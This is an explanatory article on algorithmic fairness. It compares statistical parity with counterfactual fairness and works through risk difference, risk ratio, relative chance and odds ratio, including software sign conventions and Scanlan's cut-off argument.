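# Statistical parity and counterfactual fairness: what the two kinds of measure show and how they compare

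## What do the two kinds of criterion compare?

Statistical parity and counterfactual fairness are two criteria for judging whether a hiring test, credit-scoring model or other way of making decisions discriminates by race, sex or a similar characteristic. Statistical parity requires that groups receive the favourable decision at equal rates, while counterfactual fairness requires that each person would have received the same decision had their race or sex been different. Anyone with the records can check statistical parity by counting, but checking counterfactual fairness also requires a causal model, a set of assumptions about how race or sex affects the other facts about a person.

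For example, an employer might get applications from 1,000 people in each of two groups and select 300 people from group 1 and 500 from group 2.

| | Selected | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Group 2 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The table shows that the groups fared differently, but we can't tell from it whether a given applicant, such as one of the 700 whom the employer refused in group 1, would have had the same result if they had belonged to group 2. It records each applicant's result only in the group they actually belong to.

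### Rates and statistical parity

The *protected attribute*, written A, is the characteristic on which decisions should not discriminate. Which characteristics deserve protection is a legal or ethical question, and *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) takes the answer as given. In the example, A = 1 for group 1, the disadvantaged group, and A = 2 for the comparison group.

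A *prediction* is a model's output about a person, such as an estimate of how well an applicant would do the job. A *decision* is what the institution does with it, such as hiring or refusing the applicant. Often the decision only applies a cut-off to the prediction, and the literature tends to write Ŷ ("Y-hat") for either. Ŷ = 1 stands for the favourable result and Ŷ = 0 for the refusal. Y, without the hat, stands for the outcome that the model is meant to predict, such as how well the person does the job once hired.

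The *selection rate* of a group is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision: s₁ = 300/1,000 = 0.3 and s₂ = 500/1,000 = 0.5. The *denial rate* is the share whom the employer refuses, d = 1 − s, so d₁ = 0.7 and d₂ = 0.5. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates, s₁ = s₂, or in the notation of probability

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2).

The bar means "given that". When the equation holds, the decision is statistically independent of the protected attribute, so learning an applicant's group would not change anyone's estimate of their chance of selection. (If Ŷ is a score rather than a yes or no, independence also requires the whole distribution of scores to match between the groups.) Many authors call this condition *demographic parity*, and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) also lists the name *total variation*, which refers to the difference between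 the two sides of the equation. The employer in the example misses parity, and statisticians usually express the size of the gap in one of four ways, as a difference, as either of two ratios, or as a ratio of odds.

The equation concerns probabilities, and the counts only estimate them. These estimates are good with 1,000 people in each group, but with a few dozen, a gap may be noise. This is why Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, wants auditors to run a statistical test before they declare a violation.

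*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls statistical criteria such as statistical parity *observational*, because they depend only on the joint distribution of the recorded variables, that is, on how often each combination of values occurs. One can compute them without knowing why the rates differ. According to *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), this is both the value and the limit of statistical criteria, because they describe a pattern in the outcomes, while causal approaches try to find the mechanism that produced it.

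### A small causal model

Suppose the employer selects on a test score, T, and looks at nothing else. A *causal graph* is a drawing with one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For this employer it has two arrows:

A → T → Ŷ

Group membership (A) affects the score, and the score affects the decision (Ŷ), but no arrow runs straight from A to Ŷ. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because an arrow only allows for a direct influence, while a missing arrow rules it out. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) therefore say in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that the assumptions of a causal graph lie in its missing arrows.

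The graph shows what depends on what but not how. For that, each variable needs a *structural equation*, a rule that produces its value from its causes. Here is an invented set that fits the example:

- T = U if A = 1, and T = U + 20 if A = 2
- Ŷ = 1 if T is 70 or more, and Ŷ = 0 otherwise

U is a *background variable* that stands for everything else that affects the score but lies outside the model, such as aptitude, preparation or a bad night's sleep. Suppose U is spread evenly between 0 and 100 in both groups. Members of group 1 then pass if their U is at least 70, which is true of 30% of them, and members of group 2 pass if their U is at least 50, which is true of 50%. So the equations reproduce the 300 and the 500. The 20 points might come from better schools or from a test whose wording suits group 2, but the model is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

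An *intervention* replaces one structural equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Kusner and colleagues compare it to an outside agent forcing a value on a variable, as an experimenter does in a randomised trial. The usual notation is do(·). Under do(T = 80), the employer selects everybody. Under do(A = 2), every applicant gets the extra 20 points, and the employer selects half of all 2,000.

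That half equals the selection rate in group 2 only because nothing in this graph influences both A and the score. If group membership instead had no effect on the score, and the region a family comes from affected both its group and its schooling, the records could still show 300 and 500. But setting A to 2 for everyone would then change nobody's score, and the employer would still select the same 800 of the 2,000 people. If no one recorded the region, this would be a case of *unmeasured confounding*, in which a hidden common cause makes an association differ from the causal effect.

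A *counterfactual* concerns a case whose actual result is already known. Take an applicant from group 1 who scored 60 and whom the employer therefore refused. Kusner and colleagues follow a standard procedure in three steps:

1. *Abduction.* Work out the background variable from the evidence. With A = 1 and T = 60, U must be 60.
2. *Action.* Set A to 2.
3. *Prediction.* Run the equations again with the same U. The score becomes 80, and the employer selects the applicant.

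An applicant who scored 40 would have scored 60 as a member of group 2, which is still too low. The equations imply that in group 1, 300 people pass either way, 500 fail either way, and the other 200, with scores from 50 up to 70, lost the job because of their group membership. No column in the employer's records shows this effect, and the number 200 depends on the equations as much as on the data.

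### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions by the kind of information that it takes to answer them. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sets out three levels, which other authors call rungs or layers. Applied to the employer, they look like this:

| Level | Activity | Form | Question about the applicants |
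|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Seeing | P(y ∣ x) | Do the groups have different selection rates? |
| 2. Intervention | Doing | P(y ∣ do(x)) | What share would the employer select if everyone were made a member of group 2? |
| 3. Counterfactual | Imagining | P(yₓ ∣ x′, y′) | Would the employer have selected this refused applicant had they belonged to group 2? |

In the last form, yₓ is the result that would have followed if X had been x. The terms after the bar mean that X was actually x′ and the actual result was y′.

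A model that can be used to answer questions on one level can also be used for the levels below it, but not for those above. Pearl argues that a shop cannot tell from its sales records what would happen if it doubled its prices, because customers would react to the change. Researchers also cannot tell from a controlled trial how the patients who took the drug would have done without it, because nobody can repeat the trial on the same patients. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved that for almost all structural causal models (in a precise mathematical sense), data from one level do not determine the answers on higher levels.

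The difference between an intervention and a counterfactual is harder to see, but changing one equation in the example shows it. If the equation for group 1 stays the same and the one for group 2 becomes T = 120 − U, scores in group 2 still run evenly from 20 to 120, and half its members still pass. Even an impossible experiment that assigned people to groups at random would still find pass rates of 30% and 50%. But the applicant who scored 60 in group 1 would now have scored 60 in group 2 as well, and the one who scored 40 would have scored 80. A change of group would alter the pass-or-fail result for 800 people in group 1, compared with 200 under the original equations.

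Hardly anyone would believe the new equations, which turn the weakest candidates in one group into the strongest in the other. But people would doubt them because of what they know about tests, not because of any data on selections. So verdicts can vary with the person who supplies the model. *Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) defines counterfactual fairness relative to the judge's causal model, and notes that two judges with different models may find the same criterion violated to different degrees.

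*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) places statistical parity at the level of association and counterfactual fairness at the level of counterfactuals. Some fairness criteria fall between the two, such as one from Kilbertus and colleagues that sets a condition on interventions. It concerns a *proxy*, such as a person's name, which carries information about race or sex. The distribution of predictions must stay the same whatever value someone sets for the proxy.

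Criteria at higher levels require more from the analyst. According to *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), criteria at the level of association need only data, those at the level of intervention also need a causal graph, and counterfactual criteria need the full structural equations as well. Pearl, however, allows that some properties of the equations may be enough. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) uses this ordering to rank criteria by how hard they are to deploy.

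### Groups and individuals

Statistical parity is a group-level criterion that compares totals. If the employer selected 400 people from each group, parity would hold no matter which 400 they were. Kusner and colleagues call counterfactual fairness "an individual-level definition", and it can fail for one applicant while holding for another.

This distinction is separate from Pearl's levels, because some counterfactual questions are about groups. The standard case in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) is the distribution of Y under an intervention on X, among units that actually had a different value of X. For the employer, this would be the share of group 1 that it would have selected if they had been members of group 2, which is one half under either set of equations. *Machine learning fairness notions* treats counterfactual fairness as a finer version of this group question.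 The analyst considers only those members of group 1 who match on every recorded attribute, which is close to considering a single person.

The counterfactual comparison may not quite concern a single person. In the toy model, a score of 60 determines U exactly, but a real person's record usually leaves several values of U possible. This is why the definition compares probability distributions of the prediction rather than two single predictions.

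Kusner and colleagues insist that the comparison is with the same applicant in the other group, not with a second, similar applicant. In the model, a group 1 applicant who scored 60 has a U of 60, and with the same U in group 2 would score 80. An auditor might instead pair this applicant with a group 2 applicant who also scored 60, see that the employer refused both, and wrongly conclude that group made no difference. The group 2 applicant has a U of only 40, and the other 20 points come from being in group 2.

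### Where the two families came from

The comparison of rates grew out of American civil rights law and the statistics of testing. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 put employment and admissions tests under scrutiny, and *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the burst of mathematical work that followed. In 1971 Darlington set out four fairness criteria for tests. One required zero correlation between the score and the demographic variable, which he called "starkly simple" and did not dwell on. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, zero correlation is the same as statistical parity. In the same period, Thorndike saw that judging fairness by individuals' predicted performance would conflict with judging it by how groups fare. Work on quantitative definitions largely stopped after 1976, without agreement on which one to use.

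Courts and labour economists continued to count outcomes by group. *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* (Romei and Ruggieri, 2013) describes a general legal principle of under-representation, under which a group's low share of some benefit counts as initial evidence of discrimination that the other side may rebut. Its statistical form is a table like the employer's, with groups in the rows and "granted" and "denied" in the columns. Data mining researchers later used the same table to search large sets of past decisions for signs of discrimination. In computer science, *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) examined statistical parity as a group condition and contrasted it with the individual's point of view.

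Judges had also been asking a counterfactual question. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), which Romei and Ruggieri cite, the court held that the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. This test is close to counterfactual fairness, but it holds everything else fixed, so the applicant with 60 points keeps that score and fails in either group. Kusner and colleagues let the score change with the group.

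The formal version reached machine learning in 2017, when Kusner et al. and Kilbertus et al. each applied Pearl's structural models to the fairness of predictions. Kusner et al. described theirs as the first explicitly causal approach. That claim may be slightly overstated, since Kilbertus et al. list earlier researchers who used causal methods to detect discrimination in existing data sets.

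## How do the four measures follow from statistical parity?

The four usual ways of expressing a gap between groups all come from rearranging the parity equation.

### Deriving the measures

If two groups have equal selection rates, they also have equal denial rates, so parity can be written as d₁ = d₂. Subtracting d₂ from both sides gives d₁ − d₂ = 0, where d₁ − d₂ is the *risk difference* (RD). Dividing both sides by d₂ instead gives d₁/d₂ = 1, where d₁/d₂ is the *risk ratio* (RR). Similarly, dividing both sides of s₁ = s₂ by s₂ gives s₁/s₂ = 1, where s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates and s₁/s₂ is the *relative chance* (RC).

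The *odds ratio* (OR) is one group's odds of denial divided by the other's, where the odds are the probability of being denied divided by the probability of not being denied. In the employer's case, the odds are 0.7/0.3 in group 1, or about 2.33 refusals for every selection, and 0.5/0.5 = 1 in group 2. The odds rise with the denial rate, so the OR is 1 exactly when the groups have equal denial rates, as parity requires.

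| Measure | Formula | Employer | At parity | Range | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RD | d₁ − d₂ | 0.2 | 0 | −1 to 1 | 20 more refusals per 100 applicants in group 1 than in group 2 |
| RR | d₁/d₂ | 1.4 | 1 | 0 upwards | Group 1's denial rate is 1.4 times group 2's |
| RC | s₁/s₂ | 0.6 | 1 | 0 upwards | Group 1's selection rate is 60% of group 2's |
| OR | (d₁/s₁)/(d₂/s₂) | 2.33 | 1 | 0 upwards | Group 1's odds of denial are 2.33 times group 2's |

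The three ratios have no upper limit, and each is undefined when its denominator is zero. For RR, this happens when the employer refuses nobody in group 2. RC falls as group 1 fares worse, while the other measures rise.

The odds ratio equals the risk ratio divided by the relative chance, which takes one line to prove:

OR = (d₁/s₁) ÷ (d₂/s₂) = (d₁ × s₂)/(s₁ × d₂) = (d₁/d₂) ÷ (s₁/s₂) = RR/RC.

For the employer, OR is 1.4/0.6 = 2.33. When group 1 is worse off, RC is below 1, so dividing RR by it always puts OR further from 1 than RR. Group 1 is 1.4 times as likely to be refused, and reading the 2.33 as a ratio of probabilities would overstate the gap. OR and RR are close only when refusals are rare. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that the odds p/(1 − p) equal p + p² + …, and the terms after the first hardly matter when p is small. With denial rates of 3% and 2%, RR is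 1.5 and OR is about 1.52.

The four measures reach their parity values together and always show the same group at a disadvantage when there is a gap, because d₁ is greater than d₂ exactly when s₁ is less than s₂. They can differ on which of two gaps is larger.

Refusals and selections have separate ratios, RR and RC, because RC cannbe calculated from RR alone. If the employer counted selections instead of refusals, RR would change from 1.4 to 0.6, which is RC. RD would change from 0.2 to −0.2 and OR from 2.33 to its reciprocal, 0.43, so neither would carry any new information. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) calls s₂/s₁, the reciprocal of RC, "the other relative risk".

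The choice of outcome can matter a lot. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* gives the example of a medical model that detects 75% of cases in a disadvantaged group and 90% in a privileged one. The ratio of detection rates is 0.83, which looks like a small disparity, but the ratio of miss rates, 25% to 10%, is 2.5. In the same paper, a test to show that two groups' rates are acceptably close needed about 1,200 people when it used the detection rate and about 11,100 when it used the miss rate.

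To show how far chance could account for a gap, Romei and Ruggieri give the usual confidence interval for the risk difference:

RD ± z × √(d₁s₁/n₁ + d₂s₂/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 1,000 applicants per group, the employer's 0.2 has an interval from about 0.16 to 0.24. With 30 per group and the same rates, it would run from about −0.04 to 0.44, which includes parity.

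### From epidemiology to discrimination discovery

The word "risk" comes from epidemiology, where it usually means the probability of getting a disease. In research on discrimination, the outcome is a refusal, so the formulas use denial rates. According to Romei and Ruggieri, RC is the exception because it comes from the literature on employment discrimination.

*A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2012) compares the measures for use in *discrimination discovery*, which is the search for discrimination in records of past decisions using data mining. A bank's records may show no gap overall even though there is one within a smaller group of applicants, for example if older women hardly ever get car loans. So the software generates a very large number of rules of the form "protected group + context → refusal", such as "black applicants who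 want a loan for a new car → no credit". For each rule, it builds a two-by-two table from only the records that fit the context and computes a measure from the table. A human analyst then looks at the highest-ranked rules, because there are too many to review them all.

A yes-or-no test of parity was not enough for this use because thousands of contexts will miss parity by some amount, and the measure determines which ones the analyst sees.

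Machine learning researchers mostly switched to selection rates, since their models predict the favourable outcome. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) lists the measures in this form. The *mean difference*, s₂ − s₁, equals RD, because s₂ − s₁ = (1 − d₂) − (1 − d₁) = d₁ − d₂. Earlier authors also called it the *discrimination score*. The *impact ratio*, s₁/s₂, is RC. The survey's odds ratio divides group 2's odds of selection by group 1's, which again gives 2.33. RR is the only measure without a simple equivalent, since writing it in selection rates alone gives the clumsy (1 − s₁)/(1 − s₂).

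### "Relative chance" and "relative change"

Pedreschi and colleagues call s₁/s₂ the "relative chance", as do Romei and Ruggieri. The name fits because the ratio compares one group's chance of getting the benefit with the other's. "Relative change" in a list with the risk difference, risk ratio and odds ratio is probably a misspelling of "relative chance".

The misspelling is unfortunate because relative change has an ordinary meaning, which is a difference divided by its starting value. For denial rates, this is

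(d₁ − d₂)/d₂ = d₁/d₂ − 1 = RR − 1,

or 0.4 for the employer: group 1's denial rate is 40% higher than group 2's. Parity gives 0, not 1. Epidemiologists call this quantity the *excess relative risk*, which *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) traces to Cole and MacMahon in 1971. For selection rates, the ordinary relative change is RC − 1, or −0.4. (The two 0.4s match only because group 2's selection and denial rates both happen to be 0.5.) So someone who reads "relative change: 0.6" in the ordinary sense would think that a rate had risen by 60%, when the figure means that group 1's selection rate is 40% lower.

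Other names for the ratio can also be confusing. Pedreschi and colleagues note that it is also called the "selection rate", a term that elsewhere means the share of a single group that gets the benefit. In medicine, the ratio corresponds to the *survival ratio*, which is the risk ratio with the good and bad outcomes swapped. Some authors define "risk ratio" using selection rates, so it is safer to identify the measure by its formula than by its name.

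### Whole populations, several groups and scores

Some versions of the measures compare group 1 with everybody instead of with group 2. The employer refused 1,200 of 2,000 applicants, an overall denial rate d of 0.6. Pedreschi and colleagues define three such versions:

- the *extended difference*, d₁ − d, which is 0.1
- the *extended ratio*, d₁/d, which is about 1.17
- the *extended chance*, s₁/s, where s = 1 − d is the overall selection rate, which is 0.75

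All three values are closer to parity than the originals because group 1 is part of the population it is compared with. The extended difference is RD multiplied by group 2's share of the applicants, here 0.2 × 0.5. If group 1 made up 90% of applicants and the rates stayed the same, the extended difference would fall to 0.02, though no group 1 applicant would be better off. Pedreschi and colleagues tested the measures on the German credit data, a public set of 1,000 bank customers, and the extended ratio was again closer to parity. Among the 1,000 top-ranked rules for each measure, RR ranged from 2.1 to 9.5 and the extended ratio from 1.23 to 1.81.

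Žliobaitė's *normalised difference* instead divides RD by the largest difference that the number of places allows. The gap against group 1 would be largest if the employer gave all 800 places to group 2, which would make the selection rates 0 for group 1 and 0.8 for group 2. The normalised difference is therefore 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

With more than two groups, there are several ways to choose which comparisons to make. For k groups, Žliobaitė lists three options: compare every pair, which takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons; compare each group with all the others combined, which takes k; or compare each group with one reference group, which takes k − 1. She recommends reporting the largest gap, on the advice of legal experts she talked to. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a software library for measuring fairness, uses the highest selection rate minus the lowest, and the lowest divided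 by the highest. If the employer had a third group with a selection rate anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5, the difference would still be 0.2 and the ratio would still be 0.6.

*Differential Fairness* extends the ratios to groups defined by several attributes at once, such as black women or older men. It takes the logarithm of the ratio for every outcome and every pair of groups, and limits the largest in absolute value. For the employer, the refusals give ln 1.4 ≈ 0.34 and the selections give −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51, so the result is 0.51. Using the larger value avoids the choice between RR and RC.

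If a system produces scores instead of decisions, it has no selection rates until someone picks a cut-off, and that choice affects the measures. In the causal model from the previous section, group 1's scores run evenly from 0 to 100 and group 2's from 20 to 120. A cut-off of 70 gives selection rates of 0.3 and 0.5, so RD is 0.2 and RC is 0.6. A cut-off of 90 gives rates of 0.1 and 0.3, so RD is still 0.2 but RC falls to 0.33. Full statistical parity for scores requires equal selection rates at every cut-off.

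One can also compare average scores, which differ by 20 points here, or use the *area under the curve* (AUC). Here, AUC is the probability that a random member of group 2 outscores a random member of group 1, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 at parity and 0.68 for these scores. Žliobaitė notes that for yes-or-no decisions AUC equals 0.5 + RD/2, so it gives the same information as RD. For the employer, it is 0.6. For scores, an AUC of 0.5 doesn't guarantee parity, since one group's scores could be more spread out than the other's around the same middle.

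### Names and signs in software

Auditors usually get these numbers from a software package, and packages differ in what they call the measures and which group they put first. IBM's *Statistical parity difference*, a help page from 2022, subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's, so the employer would get −0.2. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, calls the gap the "difference in positive proportions in predicted labels" (DPPL) and subtracts the disfavoured group's rate from the favoured group's, which gives 0.2. IBM's *Watson OpenScale fairness metrics* uses "disparate impact" for the ratio of selection rates, so if 80% of unprivileged applicants and 100% of privileged ones get a favourable prediction, the disparate impact is 80%.

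| Software | Name | Formula | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Demographic parity difference | highest rate − lowest rate | 0.2 |
| Fairlearn | Demographic parity ratio | lowest rate/highest rate | 0.6 |
| IBM | Statistical parity difference | s₁ − s₂ | −0.2 |
| IBM | Disparate impact | s₁/s₂ | 0.6 |
| AWS | DPPL | s₂ − s₁ | 0.2 |

Fairlearn's versions are unsigned, so users can't tell from a difference of 0.2 which group did worse. With the signed versions they can, if they know the convention. That convention can be inconsistent even within one company's documentation. IBM's *Statistical parity difference evaluation metric*, from 2025, describes a value below 0 as a benefit to the monitored group, which is the opposite of what the 2022 formula implies if the monitored group is the unprivileged one. It also gives the range as 0 to 1, which would rule out negative values. It seems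 safest to run a small example with a known answer before trusting the sign.

"Disparate impact" is a questionable name for a ratio. In law, it means discrimination in which an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, and proving it takes more than one number. Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Trust Fair-AI?*, call the usage wrong and prefer "selective risk ratio". They also give "statistical parity" as another name for the risk difference (RD), but parity is a condition, and RD is one way to express how far a system is from meeting it. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* more carefully calls RD *a measure of* statistical parity.

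### Parity as a training constraint

Developers can also use these measures while they build a model. Training normally means searching for the parameters that minimise the *loss*, a measure of the model's errors on past cases. To bring in parity, the developer adds a condition:

minimise the loss, subject to −τ ≤ RD ≤ τ,

where τ (tau) is the largest gap that the developer will accept. This is harder than it looks, because RD depends on a head count. Suppose the model gives each person a score h and selects everyone whose h is above 0. A small change in the parameters usually moves nobody across the line, so RD stays the same, and then it jumps when somebody crosses. A search algorithm that feels its way downhill gets no slope to follow. Such algorithms work best on *convex* functions, which are shaped like a bowl, so that any point that is the lowest in its neighbourhood is also the lowest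 overall.

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, dealt with this by first writing the risk difference as a sum:

RD = s₂ + d₁ − 1,

which for the employer is 0.5 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.2. They then replaced the head count with a *surrogate*, a function that changes gradually with each person's score. Researchers already did this for the loss. But the parity condition has an upper and a lower limit, and the lower limit reverses the sign of RD, which turns a bowl upside down. With one curved surrogate for both limits, the problem is no longer convex, and the known methods can only find local solutions. Zhang and colleagues used a convex surrogate for the upper limit and a *concave* one (an upside-down bowl) for the lower limit. The sign reversal then turns the concave function into a convex one, and the whole problem becomes efficient to solve.

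There is a catch, which is that a model can satisfy the surrogate condition and miss the real one. Zhang and colleagues constructed a small data set in which the surrogate gap is 0 and the real gap is 0.25, and another in which the real gap is 0 and the surrogate gap is 0.5. In the second data set, the constraint would throw out a model that meets parity. So they proved bounds that connect the two. Let R be the model's surrogate gap, R_min the lowest surrogate gap that any model could have on the data, and RD_min the lowest real one. For the common "hinge" surrogate, which is flat up to a point and then rises in a straight line, the upper bound is

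RD ≤ RD_min + (R − R_min).

A developer who wants a real gap of at most τ can therefore require R ≤ τ − RD_min + R_min. A similar bound covers the lower limit.

Zhang and colleagues also showed how to tell when a constraint is unnecessary. A model produces the largest possible RD by selecting exactly those people whose recorded features make them at least as likely to belong to group 2 as the average person in the data. Reversing that rule gives the lowest RD. If both extremes lie within τ, so does the RD of every model trained on the data. In their example, 51 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women have high grades, so a college that decides on grades alone can't produce a gap of more than 3 percentage points.

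Real data rarely look like this. On Adult, a set of 48,842 US census records that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000, the largest possible gap between men and women was 0.967. Four standard types of model trained without a constraint had gaps between 0.32 and 0.45. The constrained models of Zhang and colleagues reached much smaller gaps than two earlier methods, and had a lower loss than one of them at the same gap.

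The same approach works for a ratio of selection rates. Zhang and colleagues call s₂/s₁ the "risk ratio", which is 1/RC in the terms used here. The condition s₂/s₁ ≤ τ looks awkward, but multiplying out gives s₂ − τs₁ ≤ 0, or equivalently

s₂ + τd₁ − τ ≤ 0,

which is again a weighted sum of head counts and can take the same surrogates. With τ = 1.25, the employer's figures give 0.5 + 0.875 − 1.25 = 0.125, so it fails. The odds ratio doesn't simplify in this way, because clearing its fractions leaves products of rates instead of sums. This may be one reason why it is less common as a training constraint than as a summary of finished decisions.

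Later work has focused more on which constraint to impose than on how to impose it. For *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) spoke to five research teams that had used either the difference or the ratio in training. All five had chosen the difference because earlier papers had. Yeh and colleagues proved that the ratio gap, measured as 1 minus the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger, equals the difference divided by the larger rate. For the employer's selection rates, that is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which matches 1 − 0.6. Since no rate exceeds 1, the ratio gap is never smaller than the difference. Training a model to keep the ratio gap below 0.1 therefore also keeps the difference below 0.1, but keeping the difference below 0.1 does not guarantee the same for the ratio gap. They therefore recommend the ratio unless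 the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. The proof holds for any rate between 0 and 1, although their experiments used error rates and accuracy, not selection rates.

*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) also uses the ratio, on the grounds that a difference ignores how large the risks were to begin with. It argues that earlier theoretical results about differences don't carry over to ratios.

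## When do the four measures disagree?

The four measures always agree on whether a system meets parity, but they can disagree about which of two systems misses it by more.

### The same gap at opposite ends of the scale

Suppose a lenient lender refuses 2% of applicants from group 1 and 1% from group 2, while a strict lender refuses 99% and 98%.

| Lender | d₁ | d₂ | RD | RR | RC | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
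| Lenient | 2% | 1% | 0.01 | 2 | 0.99 | 2.02 |
| Strict | 99% | 98% | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.5 | 2.02 |

The two lenders have the same RD and the same OR. The lenient lender is much worse by RR, because it refuses group 1 twice as often as group 2. The strict lender is much worse by RC, because it gives loans to group 1 half as often as to group 2.

The strict lender grants loans to 1% of group 1 and 2% of group 2, while the lenient lender denies loans to 2% of group 1 and 1% of group 2. Swapping "granted" and "denied" therefore exchanges RR and RC, but the gaps in RD and OR stay the same size.

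With 10,000 applicants in each group, each lender refuses 100 more people from group 1 than from group 2. The lenient lender refuses 200 people from group 1 and 100 from group 2, while the strict lender lends to 100 people from group 1 and 200 from group 2.

Gaps like these also appear in tests of AI models. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) showed photographs of faces to eight models and asked questions about hiring, the law and healthcare, such as whether the person looked sick. One model, InternVL3, gave an adverse answer to healthcare questions for 0.9% of Black faces and 0.1% of Asian ones, a difference of 0.8 percentage points and a ratio of 9. Another, LLaMA-3.2-Vision, did so for 58.0% of men and 46.2% of women, a difference of 11.8 points but a ratio of only 1.3. The paper therefore reports both the difference and the ratio.

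### Moving the cut-off

An employer can change all four measures by moving the pass mark, even if the applicants stay the same. Suppose test scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, and group 2's average is half a standard deviation higher. A pass mark that selects 50% of group 2 selects 31% of group 1, and a lower one that selects 95% of group 2 selects 87% of group 1. Switching from the higher pass mark to the lower one moves RC (0.62 to 0.92) and RD (0.19 to 0.08) closer to parity, but moves RR (1.38 to 2.5) and OR (2.24 to 2.74) further from it.

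The ratios behave this way because, for these two bell curves, a score's frequency in group 1 divided by its frequency in group 2 is high for low scores and falls steadily as scores rise. RR is the average of this frequency ratio over the group 2 members below the cut-off, and RC is its average over those above. Lowering the cut-off leaves only the lowest scores below it, where group 1 is most over-represented, so RR rises. The scores that move above the cut-off have a higher frequency ratio than those already there, so RC also rises, towards 1.

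The lawyer James Scanlan has written about this pattern since 1987, and at length in *Race and Mortality Revisited* (2014). He argues that as an outcome becomes rarer, the relative gap in rates of suffering it tends to grow, while the relative gap in rates of avoiding it tends to shrink. One of his examples is a hepatitis B vaccination requirement for school entry. Among fifth-graders, the requirement came with a rise in vaccination from 8% to 46% for white pupils and from 3% to 33% for black pupils. Among ninth-graders, the rates rose from 46% to 89% and from 32% to 84%. The ratio of vaccination rates moved towards parity in both grades, and the original researchers concluded that the disparity had shrunk. But the ratio of non-vaccination rates moved away from parity, from 1.05 to 1.24 in the fifth grade and from 1.26 to 1.45 in the ninth. The difference between the two groups' rates grew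 from 5 to 13 percentage points in the fifth grade and shrank from 14 to 5 in the ninth.

Measures can also disagree about trends over decades. The National Research Council's *Socioeconomic Differences in Adult Mortality and Health Status* (1994) cites a finding that class inequality in infant mortality in England and Wales rose between 1921 and 1970–72 when measured by deaths, but fell when measured by survivors.

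Lambert and Subramanian (2012) derived Scanlan's rule from a formal definition of a disadvantaged group. Thomas and Hettmansperger (2017), in *Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX*, proved that the rule holds whenever the frequency ratio described above never rises with the score. Normal distributions meet this condition at every score only if their spreads are equal, and even a small difference in spread is enough to break the rule. In one of their examples, group 2 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and group 1 has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.1. At a cut-off of 1.5, both groups have a selection rate of 16%, so parity holds exactly. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 moves RC away from parity, to 0.93, whereas under Scanlan's rule it would move closer. At cut-offs above 1.5, group 1 has the higher selection rate.

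Scanlan also uses the pattern to argue against all four measures. He imagines four employers who hire from groups whose scores are half a standard deviation apart, and who differ only in where they set the cut-off:

| Employer | s₂ | s₁ | RD | RR | RC | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 9.0% | 0.11 | 1.14 | 0.45 | 2.53 |
| B | 40% | 22.6% | 0.17 | 1.29 | 0.57 | 2.28 |
| C | 70% | 51.0% | 0.19 | 1.63 | 0.73 | 2.24 |
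| D | 80% | 63.4% | 0.17 | 1.83 | 0.79 | 2.31 |

Employer A is the worst by RC and OR, D by RR, and C by RD. RC and RR rank the employers in opposite orders, and so do RD and OR. Scanlan thinks it absurd to say that one employer is more biased in selecting and another in rejecting, since the same forces produce both rates. He would instead use the two selection rates to estimate the distance between the groups' average scores, assuming the scores are normally distributed. That distance is 0.5 standard deviations for all four employers.

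Scanlan's method works only if its assumption about the scores is right. In the first employer's causal model, where scores are evenly spread, the averages are 0.69 standard deviations apart, but the method gives 0.52 at a cut-off of 70 and 0.76 at a cut-off of 90. RD stays constant as the cut-off changes if scores are evenly spread, and OR stays constant if they follow the logistic curve, which looks much like a normal one. Choosing a measure that the cut-off doesn't affect therefore requires knowing the shape of the distributions.

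Thomas and Hettmansperger object that Scanlan applies his rule to arrests and school discipline, where there may be no underlying score or single cut-off. A more basic problem is that his measure estimates how far apart the groups are before the decision, so someone who wants to know how many people lose out because of the decision would still need RD.

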